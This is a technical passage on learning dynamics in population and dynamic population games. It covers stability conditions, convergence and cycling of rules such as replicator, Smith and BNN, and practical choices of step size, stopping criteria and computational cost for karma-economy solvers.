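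Positive correlation alone does not guarantee convergence in stable games. Sandholm shows this with a modified BNN rule for rock-paper-scissors, under which agents rarely switch to an action while the action it beats is doing well. The modified rule still has positive correlation, but it cycles from many starting points, even with payoffs of 3 for a win and −2 for a loss, under which the original BNN rule converges.

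### A stability condition for dynamic population games

Elokda and colleagues apply the same definition to the static game that has the same equilibria as the dynamic one. Take any two social states (d, π) and (d′, π′), with net flows w and w′ and action values Q and Q′. The dynamic population game is stable if, for all such pairs,

(d − d′)·(w − w′) + Σ (π(·|x) − π′(·|x))·(Q(x,·) − Q′(x,·)) ≤ 0, with the sum running over all states x.

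With several types, the left-hand side is the sum of these expressions over the types. The game is strictly stable if the inequality is strict whenever the two social states differ.

According to Elokda and colleagues, the stationary Nash equilibria of a stable game form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. This set attracts all paths under the best response and Smith dynamics. They also report that a strictly stable game has exactly one equilibrium, which attracts all paths under the replicator, best response, Smith and projection dynamics. For the replicator, this again applies only to paths that start with every action of the equilibrium in use.

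In the strict case, it does not matter that the loop updates the policy and the state distribution by different rules. With the replicator, for instance, every path lowers the sum of half the squared distance of d from its equilibrium value and 1/η times the relative entropies of the policies in all the states.

If the game is stable but not strictly stable, the mixture of rules does matter. The theorems for static games assume that every population follows the named rule, including the nature population, but in the loop this population follows the projection rule. The projection rule can then circle forever. Suppose there are three states and agents have no choices to make. Wherever an agent is now, its probability of being in state i next period is dᵢ + wᵢ, with

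w₁ = 0.1(d₃ − d₂), w₂ = 0.1(d₁ − d₃) and w₃ = 0.1(d₂ − d₁).

The only stationary distribution has a third of the agents in each state. The net flow is at right angles to the line from this distribution to d, so d circles it at a constant distance. (Far from the centre, the formulas need an extra inward term to keep the probabilities valid, but this term also satisfies the condition.) There is no policy here, so changing the policy rule cannot help. Updating d by the Smith rule as well would restore the guarantee.

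Checking the condition in a large game is hard. With 20 states and 5 actions in each, a social state has 99 free numbers, and the inequality must hold for every pair of social states. A program can test random pairs, but this can only disprove stability.

### The token game fails the test and still converges

In the token game, let w be the net flow into the token state and D = Q(use) − Q(wait). The condition for two social states then becomes 2ΔdΔw + ΔπΔD ≤ 0, where Δ is the difference between the two states. The factor of 2 appears because the share without a token changes by −Δd.

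Compare two situations in which nearly everybody holds a token and uses it:

| d | π | w | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.80 | −0.953 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.986 |

The expression is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.033, or about 0.003. This is positive, so the token game is not stable.

The condition holds near the equilibrium but fails in the distant corner near d = π = 1. For small differences a in d and b in π, the expression near the equilibrium is −2a² − 2.1ab − 1.1b², which is negative unless a and b are both zero. Near the corner it is about −3a² − 3.52ab − 0.81b², which can be positive. With a = 1 and b = −2.17, for example, this quadratic is about 0.8.

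The test's result can also depend on the units of payoff. Doubling all payoffs doubles Q but leaves the net flows unchanged, so it changes the relative size of the two terms without changing the equilibria. But for the token game, no choice of units makes the expression negative in every direction near d = π = 1.

The game nevertheless converges under several rules. The replicator proof above compared each state only with the equilibrium, never with other states. Sandholm notes that the proof needs nothing more than this. For the token game, the weaker requirement is

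2(d − 0.5)w + (π − 0.5)D < 0 at every social state except the equilibrium.

Writing e = d − 0.5, f = π − 0.5 and k = 5.5/(5.5 + 9π), the left-hand side equals

−[(1 + 2π)e² + (1 + 4kπ)ef + 2kf²].

The bracket is positive for all e and f that are not both zero if (1 + 4kπ)² < 8k(1 + 2π), which holds for every π from 0 to 1. The left and right sides are 1 and 8 at π = 0, 4.41 and 8.8 at π = 0.5, and 6.34 and 9.10 at π = 1. The replicator therefore converges to the equilibrium from every start with 0 < π < 1, and projection converges to it from every start. At the earlier starting point of d = 0.8 and π = 0.2, with η = 1, the replicator's Lyapunov function is 0.313 and falls at a rate of 0.117.

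This test requires knowing the equilibrium in advance. For Smith and BNN, we can avoid this requirement by using the divergence, which is the rate at which the area of a small patch of starting points grows or shrinks as the points follow their paths. The divergence equals the slope of ḋ with respect to d plus the slope of π̇ with respect to π.

The first slope is −0.5 − π. The second depends on the slope of D with respect to π, which is −5.5(9 + 22d)/(5.5 + 9π)² and always negative. Under Smith, π changes at the rate η(1 − π)D when D is positive and ηπD when it is negative. In both cases, a higher π lowers the rate of change, so the second slope is never positive. The same is true of BNN, with (1 − π)² and π² in place of 1 − π and π. The divergence is therefore at most −0.5 everywhere, for any η.

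After 10 time units, any patch of starting points has shrunk to less than 0.7 per cent of its area. This rules out a closed cycle, because the region inside it would keep its area. In two dimensions, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that if a bounded region contains no cycles or loops through rest points, any path that stays in it approaches a rest point. Under the Smith and BNN dynamics, the only rest point is the equilibrium.

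This argument works only with two free numbers. In three or more dimensions, volumes can shrink while paths keep moving for ever.

### A condition that even simple decision problems can fail

The stability condition can fail even if agents do not affect one another. Suppose an employed worker can keep working for a payoff of 1 per period or quit for a payoff of 0. An unemployed worker gets 0 and has an even chance of a job next period. The discount factor is 0.9. Working is better than quitting under any policy.

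Let π now be the probability that an employed worker keeps working. If π = 0, the advantage of working is 1, because a worker who expects to quit next period values the job little. If π = 1, the job is worth 10 and the advantage is 2.64. For two social states with the same d and these two policies, the expression in the condition is 1 × 1.64, which is positive. Yet every rule with Nash stationarity and positive correlation raises π to 1.

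The condition fails because working more makes having a job more valuable, which makes working more attractive. Such self-reinforcement is common when agents look ahead, so failing the condition is weak evidence about whether a run will converge. Elokda and colleagues do not report checking the condition for the token economy and epidemic model they solve.

### Games in which the rules cycle

In standard rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the expression in the definition of stability is always 0. The relative entropy from the equilibrium therefore stays constant under the replicator dynamic, and so does the product of the three shares. A path that starts with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 keeps a product of 0.031, while the product at the equilibrium is 0.037, so the path circles the equilibrium and never converges to it. The Smith, BNN and best-response dynamics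 all converge in the same game.

The path never settles, but its average over time converges to the equilibrium. The logarithm of each share returns to the same value after every lap, so the gap between each action's payoff and the population's average payoff averages to zero over a lap. Since payoffs here are linear in the shares, the three actions also have equal payoffs at the average state, which is therefore the equilibrium. Reporting the average instead of the final state does not work in general, because Q is usually not linear in the social state.

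If a loss lowers the payoff more than a win raises it, BNN and Smith cycle too, as the example with the twin action showed, and the other rules do not converge either. In Sandholm's simulations with a loss of 2 and a win of 1, best response and logit also approach cycles in the interior, and the replicator spirals out towards the boundary.

Hofbauer and Sandholm designed the hypnodisk game so that a whole class of rules would fail to converge. It has three actions and a single equilibrium, where a third of the population takes each action. Close to the equilibrium, common actions have higher payoffs, which drives the population away. Far from it, rare actions have higher payoffs, which drives the population back. In the ring between these two regions, the direction in which payoffs push the population turns gradually. Under any continuous rule with positive correlation and Nash stationarity,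 every path that does not start at the equilibrium ends up cycling in the ring.

With four or more actions, paths can also be chaotic. In one of Sandholm's examples, a replicator path starts with shares of 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25, close to an equilibrium where all four shares are equal. The third action's share rises above 0.6 on some laps and stays below 0.4 on others. It is hard to predict which will happen from approximate knowledge of the path so far.

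When agents have personal states, the state distribution can oscillate even with a fixed policy, as in the earlier two-state game where all agents switch at once. Moving only a fraction of the agents at each step removes these oscillations, but it does not remove cycles in the solutions of the differential equations, like the one in the three-state example above.

Cycling and chaos are at least detectable, because the changes w and u do not shrink to zero. A program with a sensible tolerance therefore keeps running instead of reporting a false equilibrium.

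### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each population responds to its own payoffs and not to those of other populations. All the rules covered so far are uncoupled.

Sandholm illustrates the theorem with mismatching pennies, a game in which agents in three populations each choose heads or tails. Agents in population 1 want to differ from population 2, those in population 2 from population 3, and those in population 3 from population 1. At the only equilibrium, half of each population plays heads.

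At this equilibrium, both actions have the same payoff, and no population's payoffs depend on its own shares. If only population 1 shifts slightly towards heads, its two payoffs remain equal, so every mix is a best response and a rule with Nash stationarity does not move it back. In the linearised system, each population therefore has zero effect on its own rate of change. These effects have the same sum as the eigenvalues, whose real parts are the growth rates of small disturbances, so the eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless all the real parts are zero, at least one is positive and some disturbances grow. Under the Smith dynamic with η = 1, the eigenvalues are −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i, so almost every small disturbance spirals outwards and grows roughly like e^(0.5t).

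A dynamic population game with three types and a single state can contain mismatching pennies, so the loop fails to converge on it with any smooth rule that has Nash stationarity. The theorem does not rule out convergence in particular classes of games, such as stable games, and it does not apply to rules with memory or to programs that use one population's payoffs to update another's behaviour.

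*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Jason Milionis and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) considers any continuous rule, coupled or uncoupled, that determines the players' next mixed strategies from their current ones, in discrete or continuous time. It proves that in some games, every such rule has starting points from which play does not converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if the rule was designed for that game.

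The games used in this proof are degenerate, so small changes in payoffs can remove the obstacle. But the paper has a similar impossibility result for approximate equilibria with a small enough tolerance. That result covers a set of games of positive measure, so randomly chosen payoffs have a positive chance of producing one of them. Both results still allow a rule to converge from most starting points and a program to find equilibria by a different kind of search. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that a tractable rule that converges in every game would make equilibria easy to compute, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

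### Checking the rule and the game separately

The proofs for stable games need a new Lyapunov function for each rule. In 2013, Michael Fox and Jeff Shamma proposed a more modular approach based on passivity, an idea from control engineering. They treat the rule and the game as two systems connected in a loop. The rule turns payoffs into population shares, and the game turns those shares back into payoffs.

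A rule is δ-passive if it has a storage function S, which is never negative and grows at a rate of at most ẋ·Ṗ, where P is the vector of payoffs. Engineers think of S as stored energy and of ẋ·Ṗ as the rate at which the payoffs supply it. In a stable game with smooth payoffs, ẋ·Ṗ is never positive, so S cannot grow. If S also falls whenever the population is not at rest, the population converges to the set of equilibria. The quantity listed for Smith in the table above is its storage function.

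One can therefore check each rule and each game once, then combine any rule that passes with any game that passes. Murat Arcak and Nuno Martins generalised the method in 2021 to δ-dissipativity, which allows other formulas for the energy supply. Anderson, Li and colleagues extended it to games with a continuum of actions in *Evolutionary Games on Infinite Strategy Sets* (2023). They also found a version of the war of attrition, a game about how long to hold out against an opponent, that converges in all its finite approximations but not with a continuum of actions. Convergence on a grid of actions therefore does not prove that the original game converges.

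The method also allows payoffs with memory. This suits dynamic population games, where the state distribution can serve as the game's memory, with the policy as input, Q as output, and d adjusting gradually in between. In the token game, suppose π rises by 0.01 from its equilibrium value and stays there. D immediately falls by 0.011. Holders then spend their tokens faster, d falls by 0.005, and the road becomes quieter, so D settles 0.0055 below its original value without ever rising above it. For small oscillations of π at any frequency, the part of D's response that is in step with π is also negative. This is the linear form of the method's requirement on the game, so any δ-passive rule that loses energy away from rest converges from points near the equilibrium, whatever the value of η.

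### Anticipatory payoffs

The replicator is not δ-passive, so Martins and others instead adopted counterclockwise dissipativity, which David Angeli introduced in 2006 to study feedback systems. Its requirements on the rule are weaker, since any rule with positive correlation and Nash stationarity qualifies, but its requirements on the game are stricter. A static game qualifies only if it is a potential game, though some games whose payoffs have memory also qualify.

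Earlier work with this method proved convergence without a Lyapunov function, so it could not bound how far the population might stray before converging. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, constructed such a function from the game side alone. The same function works for every qualifying rule, so the user does not need to know which one the agents follow. The result covers a replicator with 0.01 times the Smith rule added, but not the pure replicator, which lacks Nash stationarity.

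They apply it to agents who respond to where payoffs seem to be heading. A smoothed copy q of the population shares follows the current shares x with a lag, q̇ = λ(x − q), where λ is the speed of the smoothing. Agents respond to

F(x) + k[F(x) − F(q)].

The bracket is positive when an action's payoff has been rising and negative when it has been falling. If the shares change slowly, the formula roughly forecasts the payoffs k/λ time units ahead. At rest, q = x, so the bracket is zero and anticipation does not change the equilibria.

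The Lyapunov function is the gap between the highest possible potential and f(x), plus k times a Bregman divergence. The divergence measures how far x is from q by the gap between f at x and the tangent plane to f at q. If f is strictly concave, the Lyapunov function falls along every path, and the population converges to the only equilibrium. Jeng and Martins also allow a more general version, in which the bracket contains the slopes of a separate, strictly concave function instead of F, and f need not be concave. Every path still approaches the set of equilibria, and if there are finitely many, only local maxima of f are stable.

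In their example, drivers choose between three routes. At equilibrium, the routes have shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the delay on each is 8. All drivers start on the second route, where the delay is 20, compared with 5 and 4 on the others. Without anticipation, they reach the equilibrium within a fraction of a time unit. With k = λ = 1, they anticipate that the other routes will fill up, so they move more gradually and take longer to reach the equilibrium.

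The proof does not extend directly to dynamic population games. The theorem for anticipatory payoffs requires a potential, which the static game representing a dynamic game usually lacks. For the token game, a potential would require the effect of π on the net flow to match the effect of d on D after allowing for the factor 2, but the two effects are −1 and −1.1 at the equilibrium, and −2 and −1.52 at d = π = 1.

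## Step sizes, speed and rigidity: comparing the rules in practice

Convergence theorems for the differential equations do not determine how large a step to take, how long a run will last or when to end it. Most of these choices affect only whether the run reaches equilibrium and how fast, because d and π come to rest at the same points for any time step h and any policy rate η. The exception is the greediness λ of smoothed best response, which also shifts the rest point.

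### One package's recommended settings

An open-source Python package from 2024 computes equilibria of karma economies, in which agents bid tokens called karma for a scarce resource. It uses smoothed best response, following the algorithm in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, which also set λ to 1,000. The package's developers recommend these settings:

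| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Greediness λ | 1,000 | The target policy is close to a pure best response |
| Step h for the state distribution | 0.20 | A fifth of the agents act in each iteration |
| Relative rate η | 0.50 | The policy moves hη = 10 per cent of the way to its target |
| Starting policy | Even | All bids are equally likely |
| Stopping | Two tests | The run ends after a maximum number of iterations, or when the social state changes by less than a threshold |

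The developers say the numbers, which they base on their own experience, are a good starting point and that users can adjust them to the problem, even during a run.

### Where to start

The package offers three starting policies: always bid nothing, always bid the maximum, or spread the probability evenly. The developers recommend the third because they saw it converge faster. With their settings, the choice affects only the early part of a run. Each iteration keeps 90 per cent of the old policy, so the starting policy's weight falls below 1 per cent after 44 iterations. The replicator, by contrast, could never leave either of the first two policies, because they are pure.

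The starting state distribution can matter more than the policy. Karma passes from agent to agent and the total never changes, so the starting distribution fixes the average balance for the whole run. Starting with an average balance of 6 rather than 10 therefore changes the game being solved. In the token game, agents spend tokens and receive new ones independently, so the starting distribution doesn't fix the average.

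It is an open question whether a karma game has only one equilibrium for a given average balance. Running the program from several starting policies is an easy way to look for others, although finding the same equilibrium every time does not prove it is unique.

### How large a step

Near its equilibrium, the token game is almost linear. Write a for d − 0.5 and b for π − 0.5. Under the Smith rule with η = 1,

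ȧ = −a − 0.5b

ḃ = −0.55a − 0.55b.

The eigenvalues of this system are −0.204 and −1.346, so any small deviation is a sum of two exponentially decaying parts, one for each eigenvalue. The slower part soon dominates, and it halves every 3.4 time units.

A simple step of length h multiplies a part with rate μ by 1 − hμ. If h is above 2/μ, this factor is below −1, and the deviation changes sign and grows at every step. The fastest rate therefore limits the step, while the slowest determines how long the run takes. For η = 1 the rules compare as follows:

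| Rule | Slowest rate | Fastest rate | Ratio | Halving time | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator, BNN | 0.119 | 1.156 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Smith, projection | 0.204 | 1.346 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Logit, λ = 10 | 0.568 | 4.18 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Logit, λ = 1,000 | 0.501 | 276 | 552 | 1.4 | 0.007 |

In the first two rows, the tighter limit is h ≤ 1, which is needed to guarantee a valid state distribution. Steps of length 1 work well here. Starting from d = 0.8 and π = 0.2, ten Smith steps of this length lead to d = 0.509 and π = 0.487. With steps of length 0.1, it takes roughly ten times as many to get as close. The shorter steps follow the differential equation more accurately, but an accurate path is unnecessary when only the equilibrium is needed.

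The step must also be small enough to keep the policy valid. Under the Smith rule, an action loses agents at a rate equal to the sum of its shortfalls against all better actions. With immediate payoffs between −1 and 1, α = 0.9 and five actions, this sum can reach 4 × 20 = 80, so hη is safe in every case only up to 0.0125. For the replicator, the limit with the same payoffs was 0.05. These limits are for the worst case, and a program can instead compute the largest safe step from the current action values.

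If deviations rotate around the equilibrium while they shrink, the eigenvalues are complex, −p ± qi, and the largest stable step is 2p/(p² + q²). With p = 0.05 and q = 1, it is 0.1. In standard rock-paper-scissors, replicator paths circle the equilibrium without approaching it, so p = 0 and simple steps of any size are unstable. With steps of 0.1, a small distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 420 steps, or four laps, although the exact path would not drift outward. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) warn in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* that this drift can carry a run to the boundary, where numerical errors occur. A fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the rates of change four times per step, almost eliminates the drift.

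### The relative rate of policy changes

If agents revise their policies at random moments, as in the model Grassi uses, η = 0.5 corresponds to one revision for every two actions. A program can also use values of η that would be implausible for people.

The table below shows how changing η affects the Smith rule in the token game. The last column uses a step of 1 divided by the fastest rate.

| η | Slowest rate | Fastest rate | Ratio | Steps to halve the error |
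|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 1.03 | 38 | 26 |
| 1 | 0.204 | 1.35 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 1.79 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 6.05 | 13 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 55.5 | 112 | 77 |

The policy limits how fast the run converges when η is small, and the state distribution does when η is large. The distribution's slowest rate cannot exceed 0.5 in this game, so raising η further only increases the fastest rate, which forces smaller steps. The best value of η here is about 1.8.

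With several types of agent, a program can also adjust how fast each type's state distribution changes. Elokda and colleagues allow the types to act at different rates. Each rate multiplies that type's dP − d, so the program can speed up a slow type without changing which distributions are stationary.

### Greediness and chatter

The best response rule keeps moving fast near a mixed equilibrium, so a finite step carries the policy past it. The best action then changes, and the next step carries the policy back. In the token game, π ends up alternating between 0.474 and 0.526 with hη = 0.1, and between 0.4975 and 0.5025 with hη = 0.01. The width of this oscillation is roughly proportional to hη, so the oscillation disappears only if the step shrinks towards zero during the run.

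Smoothed best response removes the chatter if the target changes gradually enough for the step size. Near the equilibrium of the token game, the target exceeds 0.5 by about λ/4 times the advantage of driving. With λ = 1,000, this factor is 250. The corresponding factor in the Smith rule is 0.5, so the policy reacts as strongly as it would under Smith with η = 500.

The package's recommended settings are consequently too coarse for the token game. With λ = 1,000 and η = 0.5, the largest stable step is 0.014, and the recommended step is 0.20. The run again ends up alternating between π = 0.474 and 0.526, where one action is better than the other by about 0.03. Any one of three changes makes it settle:

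- a step h below 0.014;
- a rate η below 0.034;
- a greediness λ below about 65, which allows a one-step gain of up to 0.011 at the rest point in a game with two actions.

Lowering η slows convergence only slightly in this example. With η = 0.03 the slowest rate is still 0.47, because the large λ offsets the small η near the equilibrium. Another option is to start with a small λ and raise it during the run while reducing hη.

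The same settings may suit other games. In the developers' example, a karma auction with a longer list of bids, the policy was almost a best response after 1,000 iterations. Whether the settings suit a game depends on λ times the payoffs and on how strongly the policy affects the payoffs. A user who measures the cost of a delay in cents instead of euros makes the rule 100 times as greedy, even if λ stays the same.

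Averaging also steadies an iteration that overshoots. *Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games* (2025) describes an algorithm that alternates between computing entire paths of payoffs and of population shares. To stay stable, it combines each newly computed path of shares with earlier ones in an exponential moving average. In a rock-paper-scissors example, the resulting path oscillated less than one under the Smith rule and reached the equilibrium sooner. The paper also models behaviour differently, with a revision protocol that is itself optimal, so averaging alone does not account for the gain.

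### Keeping rounding errors under control

A large λ can make the exponential function overflow or underflow. In double precision, exp(λQ) overflows when λQ exceeds about 710, so with λ = 1,000 an action value of 0.72 is too large. Action values in karma games are usually negative, because agents incur costs when they do not get the resource. If every value in a state is below −0.75, all the exponentials round to zero and the program divides zero by zero. *A self-contained karma economy* avoids both problems by first subtracting the highest λQ in the state, the same precaution as with the replicator's stored logarithms.

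Large values of λ also require accurate action values. The package finds V by applying its recursion repeatedly, starting from zero, until the changes fall below a threshold or it reaches a maximum number of passes. With λ = 1,000, an error of 0.001 in the difference between two action values multiplies the odds between the actions by 2.7. The error in V must therefore be well below 1/λ.

Rounding can also make probabilities add up to slightly more or less than 1. What happens next depends on the rule. Suppose that the probabilities in some state sum to 1 + e, where e is a tiny error, and that the program computes V as the sum of π(a)Q(a). Under the replicator, adding up the changes in all the probabilities gives

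ė = −ηVe.

The error dies out if V is positive, but grows exponentially if V is negative. With V = −10, η = 1 and steps of 0.01, each step multiplies the error by 1.1, so an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches the size of the probabilities in fewer than 400 steps. Dividing the probabilities by their sum after every step prevents this. Adding a large enough constant to all immediate payoffs would also prevent it, by making V positive without changing the equilibria.

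Under the other rules, the error in the total does not grow. It shrinks at rate η times the sum of the leads under BNN, and at rate η under logit. The Smith rule leaves it unchanged, because every gain by one action is a loss to another. The projection step restores the correct total by construction.

The state distribution behaves like the Smith rule in this respect, so its errors accumulate slowly. The package's developers advise checking regularly that the shares and the policies each sum to 1, and that the average karma balance still equals its initial value. The average balance needs its own check because rescaling the shares to sum to 1 does not generally restore it.

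### When to stop

The package's second stopping test measures how much the social state changed in the last iteration. This change depends on the step size as well as the distance from the equilibrium. In the token game under the Smith rule, the remaining distance is about 48 times the last change with h = 0.1 and about 4,900 times with h = 0.001. A threshold of 0.000001 would therefore leave an error of about 0.00005 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

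Dividing the changes by h, or testing w and u directly as the loop does, removes this dependence. A program can also estimate the remaining distance from the run. If each change is about r times the one before, the changes still to come add up to r/(1 − r) times the last one, or 49 times when r = 0.98. The estimate works once the slowest part dominates, but not near a false rest point, where the changes may be small and growing.

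The test on the largest lead Q(x, a) − V(x), which detects false rest points, also needs a tolerance, and this follows from the discount factor α. If α is 0.9 and no deviation of any length should gain more than 0.01, the largest lead must be at most 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001. Smoothed best response may never pass such a test. In the version of the token game where a trip is worth 1 − 5m, the lead at the logit rest point with λ = 100 is 0.0023, so the run would continue to its maximum number of iterations.

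Runs that cycle or chatter need that maximum to stop, but reaching it does not mean that the run succeeded. With the package's settings, π changes by 0.053 in every iteration of the token game, however long it runs. A program should therefore report which of the two tests ended the run.

### Three meanings of "rigid"

The package's developers write that the choice of algorithm matters because the state space is large and the dynamics are "rigid". They cite an earlier karma study that used the Smith rule, but they don't define "rigid" or give measurements. They mention the replicator, BNN, Smith and projection rules only as further approaches described in Sandholm's textbook. Their remarks therefore provide no evidence that any of these rules is more rigid than another.

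They also list three methods from an earlier paper on karma games, *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019): fixed-point computation, a momentum method, and simulated annealing, a form of random search. Each round of the fixed-point method computes the stationary distribution for the current policy, then improves the policy. According to the paper, this process is not guaranteed to converge in general.

"Rigid" could refer to at least three difficulties. The first is that a rule may get stuck at a policy that does not use the best action. Among the rules compared here, only the replicator has this problem, and smaller steps do not help.

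The direction of movement can also jump, as it does under best response and projection. Methods such as Runge–Kutta lose much of their accuracy at the jumps because they rely on smooth rates of change. Under projection, the jumps are mostly harmless because they happen at the boundary, where a projected step handles them directly. Under best response, they happen at the mixed equilibrium itself and cause the chatter.

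The third is stiffness, a large ratio between the fastest and slowest rates. This is probably the closest term to "rigidity" in numerical analysis. In the token game with η = 1, replicator, BNN, Smith and projection are not stiff, with ratios below 10. Logit with λ = 1,000 is stiff, with a ratio of 552. A game can also be stiff under every rule. For example, if agents leave some state only once in 1,000 periods, the distribution has a rate near 0.001 alongside others near 1.

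The usual remedy for stiffness is an implicit step, which uses the rates of change at the end of the step instead of the beginning. It multiplies a part with rate μ by 1/(1 + hμ), which is always between 0 and 1. With the package's settings, the fastest rate in the token game is 138.5. A simple step of 0.20 multiplies the part with that rate by −26.7, and an implicit step of the same size multiplies it by 0.035. But each implicit step requires solving a system of equations for the new d and π together, accounting for how every action value responds to both, so reducing λ or η is usually simpler.

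### Why speed rankings depend on the units of time

Near this equilibrium, the replicator, BNN, Smith and projection rules all change π at a rate equal to a constant times D, the advantage of driving. The constant is 0.25η for the replicator and 0.5η for Smith, which is why Smith appears almost twice as fast in the table of local rates. Doubling η for the replicator makes the two identical. If the user picks the best η for each rule, all four have the same ratio of 5.8 and need the same number of steps.

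The number of actions affects the time scale too. If we split a better action into ten identical copies, agents under the Smith formula leave a worse action ten times as fast, because the formula adds up the advantages of all the alternatives. The leads in BNN add up in the same way. The replicator is unaffected as long as the copies have the same total share as the original.

Differences that a constant factor cannot remove appear when the equilibrium excludes an action. Take two actions with fixed values, each used by half the agents. The time for the worse one to fall to a share of 0.001, with η = 1, is:

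| Rule | Worse by 1 | Worse by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 6.9 | 69 |
| BNN | 998 | 9,980 |
| Smith | 6.2 | 62 |
| Projection | 1.0 | 10 |
| Best response | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Logit, λ = 100 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

BNN is so slow here because its error near a pure equilibrium falls roughly like 1/t, while the error under the replicator and Smith rules falls exponentially. Dividing the payoffs by ten makes the first four rules ten times slower but does not affect best response.

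*Incentives-Based Mechanism for Efficient Demand Response Programs* (2014) ran the logit, replicator, BNN and Smith rules on one game, about shifting electricity use between times of day. It treats the time in which the rules run as separate from the hours of the day. Using one game removes the differences between games but not those between time scales. A fair comparison would tune hη for each rule and then count the iterations or seconds each run takes to meet the same test on leads and net flows.

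### BNN in multi-agent learning

The most detailed recent comparison of BNN with replicator methods comes from multi-agent learning, in which programs improve their play from noisy rewards. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Leading methods stop the replicator from circling in such games by adding regularisation, here a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Like the entropy bonus, this penalty shifts the rest point, so the user has to update the reference or weaken the penalty over time. BNN avoids this adjustment because it needs no penalty.

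Noise creates a different problem for BNN. The rule responds only to positive leads, so random errors do not cancel out. If an action's true lead is zero and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the positive part of the measured lead averages 0.04, so the action appears better than it is. Zhang and Stella prove that, with noise of this kind, the run stays within a neighbourhood of the equilibrium that shrinks to zero as the noise does.

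Half the sum of the squared leads measures progress. If step sizes shrink in proportion to t^(−2/3), where t is the number of steps, the expected value of this measure falls at least as fast as a constant times t^(−2/3) until it reaches the noise floor. Reducing the leads themselves tenfold could therefore take 1,000 times as many steps. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual runs may be much faster.

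The experiments used four games with added noise:

- Biased rock-paper-scissors, in which the stakes between rock and paper are 12 instead of 1. At equilibrium, players choose scissors 86 per cent of the time and rock and paper 7 per cent each, which is close to the boundary where replicator methods struggle.
- The same game with a fourth action that scores zero against everything.
- Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two simplified card games. Here neural networks represented the policy, the expected payoffs and the chance of reaching each situation.

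The comparison method was adaptively perturbed mirror descent in the rock-paper-scissors games and regularised Nash dynamics in poker. Both are related to replicator dynamics but add regularisation. Zhang and Stella judged the runs by NashConv, the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response.

With fixed payoffs, BNN generally improved faster and more smoothly, though only slightly faster in poker. The competitor sometimes finished with a lower NashConv, which Zhang and Stella attribute to BNN's noise floor. BNN's advantage was clearer when the payoffs changed during the run. In one test, the stakes between rock and paper, paper and scissors, and scissors and rock went from (12, 1, 1) to (6.5, 6.5, 1) and then (1, 12, 1). Each stage lasted 2,500 or 1,250 steps, and the changes were either sudden or gradual. BNN adapted quickly in all four versions, but no single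 setting of the competitor's penalty worked well in all of them. In Kuhn poker, where the bet size changed from 1 to 2, −2 and 6, BNN also kept a lower NashConv while the competitor oscillated.

Zhang and Stella call this the first use of BNN in multi-agent learning, but their 2025 paper with Barreiro Gomez already contained a learning algorithm based on it. That algorithm averages the last 1,000 rewards before taking the positive part, which reduces the bias from noise. In a rock-paper-scissors game with slowly changing stakes, Zhang and colleagues compared BNN and Smith versions with cross learning, a method that follows the replicator. After 2.1 million steps, cross learning was further from equilibrium than a player choosing at random. Smith approached equilibrium faster than BNN, but BNN appeared to end up closer. A rule that reacts more strongly to payoffs also reacts more strongly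 to noise, so part of this difference may come from the time scales rather than the rules.

These results are only indirect evidence about games with individual states. Two-player zero-sum games always satisfy the stability condition, but even the token game fails it. In poker the situation changes within a hand, but every hand starts afresh. In a dynamic population game, a player's balance carries over from one day to the next, and the program has to find a stationary distribution together with the policy. The rock-paper-scissors tests also favour BNN because all their actions, including the neutral one, have the same payoff at equilibrium, so BNN never has to remove an inferior action, which it does slowly.

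*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Karma Bidding Strategies* addresses agents who have token balances and learn to bid from repeated play. It studies conditions under which convergence can be proved, and in its case studies the learned policies were close to equilibrium behaviour.

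## Large state spaces: what grows, what slows down and what to use instead

The token game has two states, so one iteration takes a handful of multiplications. A karma auction with realistic balances has hundreds of states, and one iteration takes millions.

### The cost of one iteration

Suppose there are T types of agent, X states for each type and A actions in each state. The transition probabilities fill a table with T·X²·A entries, one for each combination of type, current state, action and next state. The program reads this table twice per iteration, once to get P by averaging over actions and once to calculate Q. If the probabilities depend on the social state, it also has to recompute the table in each iteration.

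For example, a karma auction with 2 urgency levels and balances from 0 to 99 tokens has X = 200 states, because each state combines an urgency level and a balance. An agent can bid any whole number up to its balance, so it has up to 100 possible bids. With 2 types, the full table has 2 × 200² × 100 = 8 million entries, but about half of them are for bids above the agent's balance.

| Task | Operations in general | In the example |
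|---|---|---|
| Average the transitions to get P | T·X²·A | 4.0 million |
| Solve the linear equations for V | T·X³/3 | 5.3 million |
| Calculate Q | T·X²·A | 4.0 million |
| Calculate the net flows | T·X² | 0.08 million |
| Apply the Smith rule, with sorting | T·X·A·log A | 0.1 million |

At a billion operations per second, 1,000 iterations take about 14 seconds, not counting the time to recompute the table. The update rule accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total, so its computing time is no reason to prefer one rule to another.

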